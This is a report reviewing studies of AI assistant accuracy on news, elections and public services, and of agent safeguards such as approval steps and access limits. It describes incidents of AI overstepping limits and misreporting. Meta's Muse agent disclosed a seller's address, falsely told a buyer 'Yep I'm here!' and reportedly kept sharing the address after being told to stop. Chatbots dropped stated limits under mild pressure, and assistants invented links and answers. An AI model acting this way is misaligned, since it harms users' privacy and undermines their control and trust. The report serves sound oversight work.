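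The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. But their report includes many of the faulty answers in full, so readers can judge those examples themselves.

### Fewer problems and fewer refusals

The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. The share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in that round to 37% of 237 in the later one, a drop too large to be due to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Both rounds are now old and don't describe the current products.

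Refusals also fell, from 3% of questions in the BBC's first round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the international round. The EBU and BBC's report describes this as part of a wider problem of overconfidence, because the assistants had become more willing to answer whether or not they could answer well.

The refusal figures are weak evidence for that. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round, so the fall in refusals mainly reflects a change in one product. Most of the questions also had a good answer, such as whether Türkiye is in the EU, so refusing to answer them would not have helped anyone.

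Better evidence comes from answers in which the assistant lacked information and did not admit it. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, yet concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An empty search supports only the answer "I found nothing", but Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests give a model no credit for that answer.

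### Links to pages and newspapers that don't exist

Three of the four assistants in the broadcasters' study produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, including some on the broadcasters' own websites. Norway's NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link on a divisive subject would think the broadcaster had quietly removed an article.

Long lists of real links can mislead too. Perplexity attached 19 links to one answer about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

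Digital Trends' *AI chatbots still struggle with news accuracy, study finds* describes an experiment in which a journalism professor asked seven AI systems for news from Québec every day for four weeks. Each system had to list the province's five most important events, rank them and link directly to an article on each. Gemini invented entire news outlets. Each system produced only about 28 lists, all about one province, so the experiment shows that an AI system can invent news outlets but is a poor basis for comparing the seven systems.

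### The same questions every day

An answer about a benefit rate can be right one month and wrong the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looks for this by asking AI models the same questions every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first ten weeks, which began in mid-July 2026. The 22 questions include simple facts and contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on five criteria:

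- The claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- The answer admits uncertainty and names good sources.
- The information is current.
- The answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
- Answers on civic questions are balanced and do not spread misinformation.

The models answered many of the questions reliably. Some of the more sensitive questions rested on a false claim, and no model repeated the central one. The models did worse when a rule or figure had changed. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations, so a reader in Scotland could receive advice that applies only in England.

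The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes an accuracy test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples of their errors.

| Subject | What the model answered | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister | DeepSeek, on 15 September: Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham had taken over in July |
| Weekly payment to asylum seekers | Gemini and Claude, in some answers: £8.86 | The rate had been £9.95 since June 2025 |
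| England's last major football trophy | Several models, on some days: 2022 | The women's team won the European Championship in 2025 |
| Small-boat arrivals, January to June 2026 | Gemini, on 4 August: 12,210 | The figure also included arrivals on 1 August |

The last error would be hard for a reader to spot. Gemini took the total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted July's 2,316. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes one day in August. Software that only rechecked the arithmetic would have missed this. Citing the official half-year figure would have avoided the problem.

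Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. This is an observation about tone, and it doesn't measure calibration. But the repeated questions do offer some evidence of overconfidence. A model that answers 2022 on one day and 2025 on another has reason to doubt itself, and someone who asks only once will see no sign of that doubt. (Some of the variation may come from changes in what the models found online.)

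Repeating a question also makes errors easier to find. If an assistant gets a question right on 80% of days, and its answers on different days are independent, a tester who asks on ten days has an 89% chance of seeing at least one error.

### Do corrections reach the models?

AI models don't always use published corrections. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published an article on the subject. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in total. A model might fail to find the new article, or find it among many pages that repeat the false claim. The trial concentrated on false claims, so its results don't measure how often models mislead people who ask ordinary questions.

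Other tests of false claims had better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class did as well with an ordinary search engine.

People who don't ask a chatbot will usually look online instead, so chatbots should be compared with web search. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had people research political issues using one or the other. Both groups ended up believing more true information and less false information, to the same extent. The experiment covered one election in one country and used short sessions. A slightly wrong date also matters less to someone researching political issues, as the participants were, than to someone registering to vote.

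### Voting rules

US election rules vary by state and sometimes by county, and they change between elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on an ongoing study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. The study tests ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

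Accuracy varied more by product than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming every product answered the same number of questions. In one answer about Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, which could lead voters to register too late and lose their vote.

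Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic said some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit replied that its internal comparison of the two had found similar results. ChatGPT also changed during the month. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now used voting information that Democracy Works compiles with election officials, so October's figures may only partly reflect the change.

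*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) compared AI answers in English and Spanish. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models with web search 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. The table shows the share of answers that were accurate and complete.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% |
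| Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Across the six models, 29% of the English answers fell short. The researchers say 12% could have misled a voter, because 6% were outdated and 6% inaccurate. The other 16% were incomplete or unclear (the figures are rounded). But the researchers' scoring guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away, so 29% is the better measure of the risk.

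These rates probably overstate the problem nationally, because the researchers deliberately included some states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models mean little. The same models were much better at resisting false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions in English about supposed election fraud, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time.

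States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found the clearest improvement. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of those from Google's AI Overviews contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none did. However, the second round covered three states instead of six. The ChatGPT result is more convincing than Google's, because Google had begun to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which leaves little room for factual errors.

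ChatGPT's answers were often incomplete even when they contained no factual errors. When asked who was running for governor, it left out at least one candidate 88.9% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers overall, but in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, which it could not identify without an address. ChatGPT can evidently refer people to the right office, and an advice service could instruct its own assistant to do so in every answer.

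Forum AI's test found the highest error rate. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed. The 36% doesn't contradict the zero from States United, because the two tests used different questions and Forum AI's election results include Grok, Gemini and Claude.

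### Benefits, tax and other services

Evidence about government services outside elections is thinner. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, built a set of about 22,000 questions and answers on subjects such as benefits, tax, immigration and employment. The institute warns that the harm from a wrong answer is "likely invisible". Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply, and no office would have a record of the mistake.

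Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that an institute found the models it tested unreliable on questions about public services, and that larger models were not always the better choice for public bodies. The institute recommends testing models rigorously before use and setting them up to define their limits and admit they can be wrong. It also advises governments against long contracts with a supplier whose model is only temporarily ahead.

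A user's question may contain a mistake that the AI fails to correct. In *Can you trust AI?*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual Isa allowance. The allowance for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the error and gave confident advice that could have led the saver to break the tax rules. This is a single example, but people who need advice have often misunderstood a rule, and a human adviser would correct the figure first.

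### Would an agent do better?

An agent could avoid some of these errors by noticing that a page about asylum payments dates from 2024, looking for a newer one and confirming the rate on the government's website. But an agent that missed the change could spread the error further. If it saved the old rate of £8.86 at the start of a task and used it to estimate a year's support, the estimate would be about £57 too low for each person, even if every later sum was correct and the final report cited a real government page.

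None of these studies measured how often either happens, because they graded answers without examining the steps behind them. An assistant that gives an outdated rate may never have searched, may have found only an old page, or may have found the new rate and ignored it. Failing to search and ignoring the new rate are tool misuse, but finding only an old page may be the fault of the search engine or the website. The broadcasters found some answers that used old sources and others that misreported current ones, but did not count them separately.

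The closest example of objective drift comes from a small test by NPR reporters. They asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York, and all five declined. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list that matched their politics, every chatbot except Gemini supplied one. After two or three messages and very mild pressure, four chatbots had dropped a limit they had just stated. It is doubtful that this counts as drift, since the developers' rules may have allowed matching candidates to a voter's stated views. The conversations were also far shorter than an agent's usual task.

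A public body could adapt Full Fact's method to its own agent. Staff would run the same 20 or so questions every day, including several whose answers had recently changed and some that contain a false assumption. If they also kept a record of the agent's steps, they could see whether a wrong answer came from a missing search, an old page or a misread result.

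## Do human review and restricted access catch these failures?

Human review catches some errors, but readers seldom open cited sources, and checking everything can take longer than doing the work by hand. Restricting an agent's access can stop it from changing records or searching in the wrong place, but can't make its answers accurate. Researchers have measured how people check AI answers, but most access limits are justified by arguments and a few incidents.

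### Do readers open the sources?

In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people rarely looked at the references that AI chat systems gave them. ChatGPT's users looked most often, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. User satisfaction was high for nearly every system, including ones with less accurate references.

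Hovering over a citation may show the page's title, which can reveal that a source is off-topic but not that a relevant-looking source fails to support the claim. If a report has five unsupported claims and a reader opens a random 12% of its citations, the reader has only about a 47% chance of finding at least one of those claims (1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 0.47), even if they spot every fault on the pages they open.

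Surveys also suggest that most people read an AI answer without opening the sources it links to. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK study that Ipsos ran for a publishers' association. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 37% for Google's AI Mode. These are stated intentions, and publishers have a commercial interest in the subject.

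Both studies concern chat systems. Deep research reports contain many more citations, so their readers might check an even smaller share. Lawyers preparing court filings have more reason to check than study volunteers, but the invented cases in court filings show that some don't.

Library staff may have to check AI answers when readers don't. In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa analysed 19 comments that library workers posted on Reddit in April 2026, in threads the researchers had started. One of the four themes was reference work as "verification and repair", in which staff trace and correct plausible but inaccurate information. The paper, published by the international library federation IFLA, concludes that AI is shifting librarians' labour towards this work. The comments can illustrate the change, but the sample is too small and self-selected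 to show how common it is.

### What helps people notice errors?

Giving readers more supporting material doesn't always help them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three groups judging AI-generated answers. One had only the source document as a PDF, another had a "TopK" aid, which appears to have shown the best-matching passages, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

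People with the AI-written explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors than people with only the PDF. They didn't trust the explanation more than the other aids, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more. The researchers suggest a cycle in which accepting answers raises trust, and trust leads to less critical reading. People with the TopK aid accepted fewer answers and tended to rely on the AI too little.

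Readers can become more suspicious of AI answers without getting better at spotting errors. If 4 of 20 answers are wrong and a reader rejects 10 of the 20 at random, the reader will reject two wrong answers and eight correct ones on average. Researchers call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones "sensitivity", and a general tendency to accept or reject answers "response bias". A warning label that changes only response bias may lead a library's readers to reject as many correct answers as wrong ones.

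Many experiments can't distinguish whether people check information from whether they believe it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier studies by what they measured. An experiment on sources and general disclaimers recorded what people believed and would share, but not whether they verified anything. A quiz experiment measured sensitivity and response bias, but it varied the chatbot's politeness, not its confidence. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a confident tone, though it plausibly makes errors harder to notice.

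### When does checking cost more than the agent saves?

An agent saves staff time only if briefing it, checking its work and repairing the faults takes less time than doing the task by hand:

briefing + (citations × checking time) + (faulty citations × repair time) < time by hand

Suppose a librarian needs three hours to compile an annotated list of 30 sources. With an agent, the librarian spends 15 minutes writing the request and reading the result, and 10 minutes repairing each faulty citation. The table shows the total time for two checking speeds. All the times are assumptions.

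| Faulty citations | Total with 4-minute checks | Total with 2-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 15% | 180 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 23% | 204 minutes | 144 minutes |
| 61% | 318 minutes | 258 minutes |

The agent stops saving time once 15% of its citations are faulty if each check takes 4 minutes, or 35% if each takes 2 minutes. The last two rows use the rates of unsupported claims that Onweller and colleagues found for the best and worst of the leading models they tested. A tool that opens each source at the relevant passage could therefore save as much time as a better model.

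The calculation doesn't account for sources the agent missed. A librarian who has to repeat the search to find them may save no time. Skipping the checks saves staff time but passes the work and the risk to the reader.

Checking a sample is a common compromise. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises students to verify every reference a model generates. For tools that extract information directly from an indexed paper, it considers a 25% sample sufficient for most purposes. The course argues for this figure but does not test it.

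A sample is better for estimating an error rate than for finding every error in a list. If two of 40 references are faulty, a random check of ten will miss both 56% of the time. The course recommends a stratified sample, which draws from each part of the material. For a long agent run, that could mean checking items from the beginning, middle and end. In the care-home search, this would have made the late preprints easier to find.

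### Limiting what an agent can do

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps). An agent that can only read a catalogue has a small action-space, but it can still have the autonomy to try a different search after an empty result.

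This combination suits reference work, where most of an agent's value comes from searching and reading. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) calls such an agent "read-first": it can search, compare and draft but cannot write to any system. The paper also describes a "prepare-and-approve" agent, which drafts a record or an email for a person to confirm. It is a position paper for small companies and reports no test of either design.

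In the reading-list example, read-only access would have kept the agent from adding trials to last year's list, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from choosing preprints or overstating its results. Removing web search would have prevented the preprint problem, because the agent couldn't have drifted from licensed databases to the open web. The lecturer would have lost the benefit of a wider search, but the limit would no longer have depended on the agent remembering it.

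The software or the account has to enforce the limit, because a tool's name alone cannot. IMDA warns that an agent with a browser can do anything a person can do with one. A library could give such an agent an account that cannot change records, so that clicking the wrong button has no effect. Combinations of tools also need restrictions, because an agent that can both read borrowing records and search the web might put a reader's details into a search query.

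Backups don't prevent mistakes, but they reduce the damage, as they did for William Baude's teaching files. They can't recall an email or take back an address already given to a buyer, so guidance recommends asking for approval before irreversible actions.

### How an approval step failed

Meta's Muse agent relied on a permission Matt Robb had given when it accepted an offer for his keyboard and gave out his address. Screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* show that Robb listed the keyboard for CA$15, so the $600 offer Mint reported appears to be an error.

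Muse has a separate approval system called Sentinel. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

When Robb set up the agent, he could permit it to message buyers once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". The reply template included the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

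The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and waited. At 9:27 the agent automatically sent him the message "Yep I'm here!", although Robb didn't know about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38. The message was overconfident as well as unwanted, because the agent had no evidence that Robb was at home.

Meta found no breach of its privacy controls but promised to make the permission prompt clearer. Both responses make sense if the software followed the permission as Meta had defined it. The prompt covered sending messages in general, but a message that accepts an offer or discloses a home address can have more serious consequences than one that describes a keyboard's colour.

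A library could make the same mistake by giving an agent permanent permission to "message readers". Staff might expect it to send messages about opening hours, but it could also promise to cancel a fine. A safer design would let the agent send routine replies on its own but require a person to approve the exact text of each message that makes a commitment, spends money or reveals personal details. Nobody has tested whether this design would have prevented Robb's problem.

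Human approval is also a poor way to enforce a limit that software can check. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse seemingly suggested Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item. Meta acknowledged that error. Ordinary code could compare each offer with the minimum.

Telling the agent to behave differently may not be enough after a failure. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Greek-language column, recounts that Robb told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked friends to test it. According to the column, Muse gave the address to five more people, though this detail is uncertain because the account is second-hand. Withdrawing the permission would still be more dependable than an instruction in the chat.

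"Always" buttons exist because constant requests for approval are tiresome. IMDA considers it impractical at scale for people to continuously oversee every agent workflow. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Staff who approve dozens of harmless searches a day may approve a harmful action just as quickly.

### Rating the risks of a research agent

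*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which helps an organisation decide which of these safeguards an agent needs. The framework was developed with Singapore's government technology agency. The organisation first lists the agent's components, design and capabilities, such as searching the internet. It then looks up the risks linked to each and rates every risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. Risks that meet the organisation's thresholds on both scales require controls.

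Khoo and colleagues apply this method to Researcher, a hypothetical agent that plans a search, reads the web and writes a report. They set the thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The table shows six of their ratings.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Controls required? | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 4 | 5 | Yes | Accuracy is a core feature, and models often invent facts on specialised topics |
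| Unreliable websites | 4 | 5 | Yes | Models have repeated satire as truth |
| Errors passed between agents | 4 | 4 | Yes | No agent has to check what earlier agents stated |
| Unqualified specialist advice | 4 | 4 | Yes | Users are likely to trust the report |
| Plans that don't meet the user's requirements | 3 | 2 | No | Such plans are rare, and users would stop using a poor agent |
| Behavior out of line with instructions | 2 | 1 | No | A person verifies the output, and the task is narrow |

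The ratings for invented content and unreliable websites fit the evidence from citation tests. The low ratings are harder to accept. When rating misaligned behavior, Khoo and colleagues assume that a person verifies the report, but when rating specialist advice, they assume that users will probably trust it. Users rarely click on references, which supports the second assumption.

Raising the impact of misaligned behavior from 2 to 4 would not bring it over the threshold, because its likelihood is rated only 1. That likelihood is for an agent doing something other than research. An agent can also ignore a reader's limits while still doing research, as some did in Zhan and colleagues' tests, so a library should rate this as a separate risk.

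ARC's only compulsory control for invented content is a warning in the interface that the agent may hallucinate. Features that let users check an answer against its source are one level lower, and methods for reducing hallucination are lower still, as best practice for high-risk systems. A warning is quick and easy to add, but it leaves the checking to users, who seldom do it. An information service would have good reason to make source checking compulsory.

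The worked example also contains a mistake that affects its list of controls. The main text names ten risks that need controls but omits invented content, which the appendix marks as relevant. It also includes risks numbered 53 and 54, although the register ends at 46. An organisation that adopts the method should select its own controls instead of copying the 17 that the paper derives from that list. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

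### How current guidance compares

IMDA's guidance is newer than ARC and puts more emphasis on whether human oversight works. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May 2026 and updated in June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and regularly auditing the approvers. Organisations can monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves a 30-source report in five seconds hasn't checked it.

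According to Khoo and colleagues' comparison, OWASP's 2025 guide to agent threats helps security engineers identify ways to attack an agent, and its remedies for tool misuse include isolating the agent and giving it the fewest permissions it needs. Those remedies also limit accidental damage, but they would not help a reader notice that a real article doesn't support a claim.

Khoo and colleagues describe the 2023 risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, as broad principles without specific technical measures. NIST has since added a profile for generative AI, which Koch and Wellbrock recommend as a reference. For a library, ARC is the most direct way to choose controls based on an agent's abilities, and IMDA is more helpful for supervising the staff who use agents. Jinio and Lastimosa's IFLA paper describes library work and does not set a standard for agents.

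### How developers choose safeguards

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on risks in agents that people use directly. Each developer ranked five risks, drawn at random from those they had rated relevant to their product, and explained the order. The researchers also asked them to map the causes and consequences of one risk, and the controls for each.

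Developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 mentioned whether people would use it, and 12 mentioned the severity of failures after release. Developers also ranked a risk higher when nobody knew how to fix it. One put leaks of confidential data high on the list because the team didn't fully understand how to prevent them.

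These priorities can favour accuracy, since users may abandon an agent that is visibly wrong. They give less protection against errors that users don't notice, such as a missing trial or a benefit that someone never claims. A library that buys an agent may need to test for those errors itself, because the supplier has less commercial reason to look for them.

Developers often controlled their agents by restricting what they could do. Fifteen described fixed actions, responses or output formats, eight limited the tools or how the agent could use them, and seven required users to confirm or revise the agent's actions. One team replaced an adaptable agent with a "predefined workflow". Another developer warned that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes.

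Many also struggled to tell whether their controls worked. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves relied on language models. A developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was "almost no way" to establish whether an output was correct. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work needed to add safeguards and keep them up to date.

The study relies on developers' reports and did not measure how often their agents failed. The developers all worked for one company and had experience with agent risks, so developers elsewhere may take fewer precautions. The counts show how many people raised a subject in an interview, so a developer who didn't mention backups may still have them.

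### Which safeguard for which failure?

The table matches each safeguard to the failure it addresses and the kind of evidence behind it.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers open the sources | Overconfidence, unsupported claims | Measured: readers seldom do it |
| AI-written explanation beside the answer | Overconfidence | Measured: people noticed fewer errors |
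| Read-only access | Tool misuse that changes records | Argued |
| Narrow tool list | Tool misuse, drift to forbidden sources | Argued |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Tool misuse, drift that leads to action | Argued, with the Muse case as a warning |
| Backups | Damage after tool misuse | Argued, with Baude's recovery as an example |
| Stronger system prompt | Objective drift | Measured in simulated trading |
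| Rules restored after compaction | Broken limits | Measured in simulated office tasks |
| Fault-finding review | Overconfidence | Measured in coding |
| Automatic link checks | Invented and dead links | Measured in search answers |

A claim marked "argued" can still be strong. An agent can't delete records through an account that lacks permission to do so, provided the software enforces the restriction correctly, and no experiment is needed to show this. But nobody has measured how much harm such limits prevent in real services or how much useful work they block. Human approval needs testing more urgently because it depends on people paying attention.

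A library could test its reviewers by adding known errors to a sample of agent reports, such as a preprint labelled as peer-reviewed or a source cited for a claim it contradicts. If staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss a substantial share of similar real ones. The library would need to remove the planted errors before any report reaches a reader. If it also recorded how long each review took, it would have its own figures for the break-even calculation.
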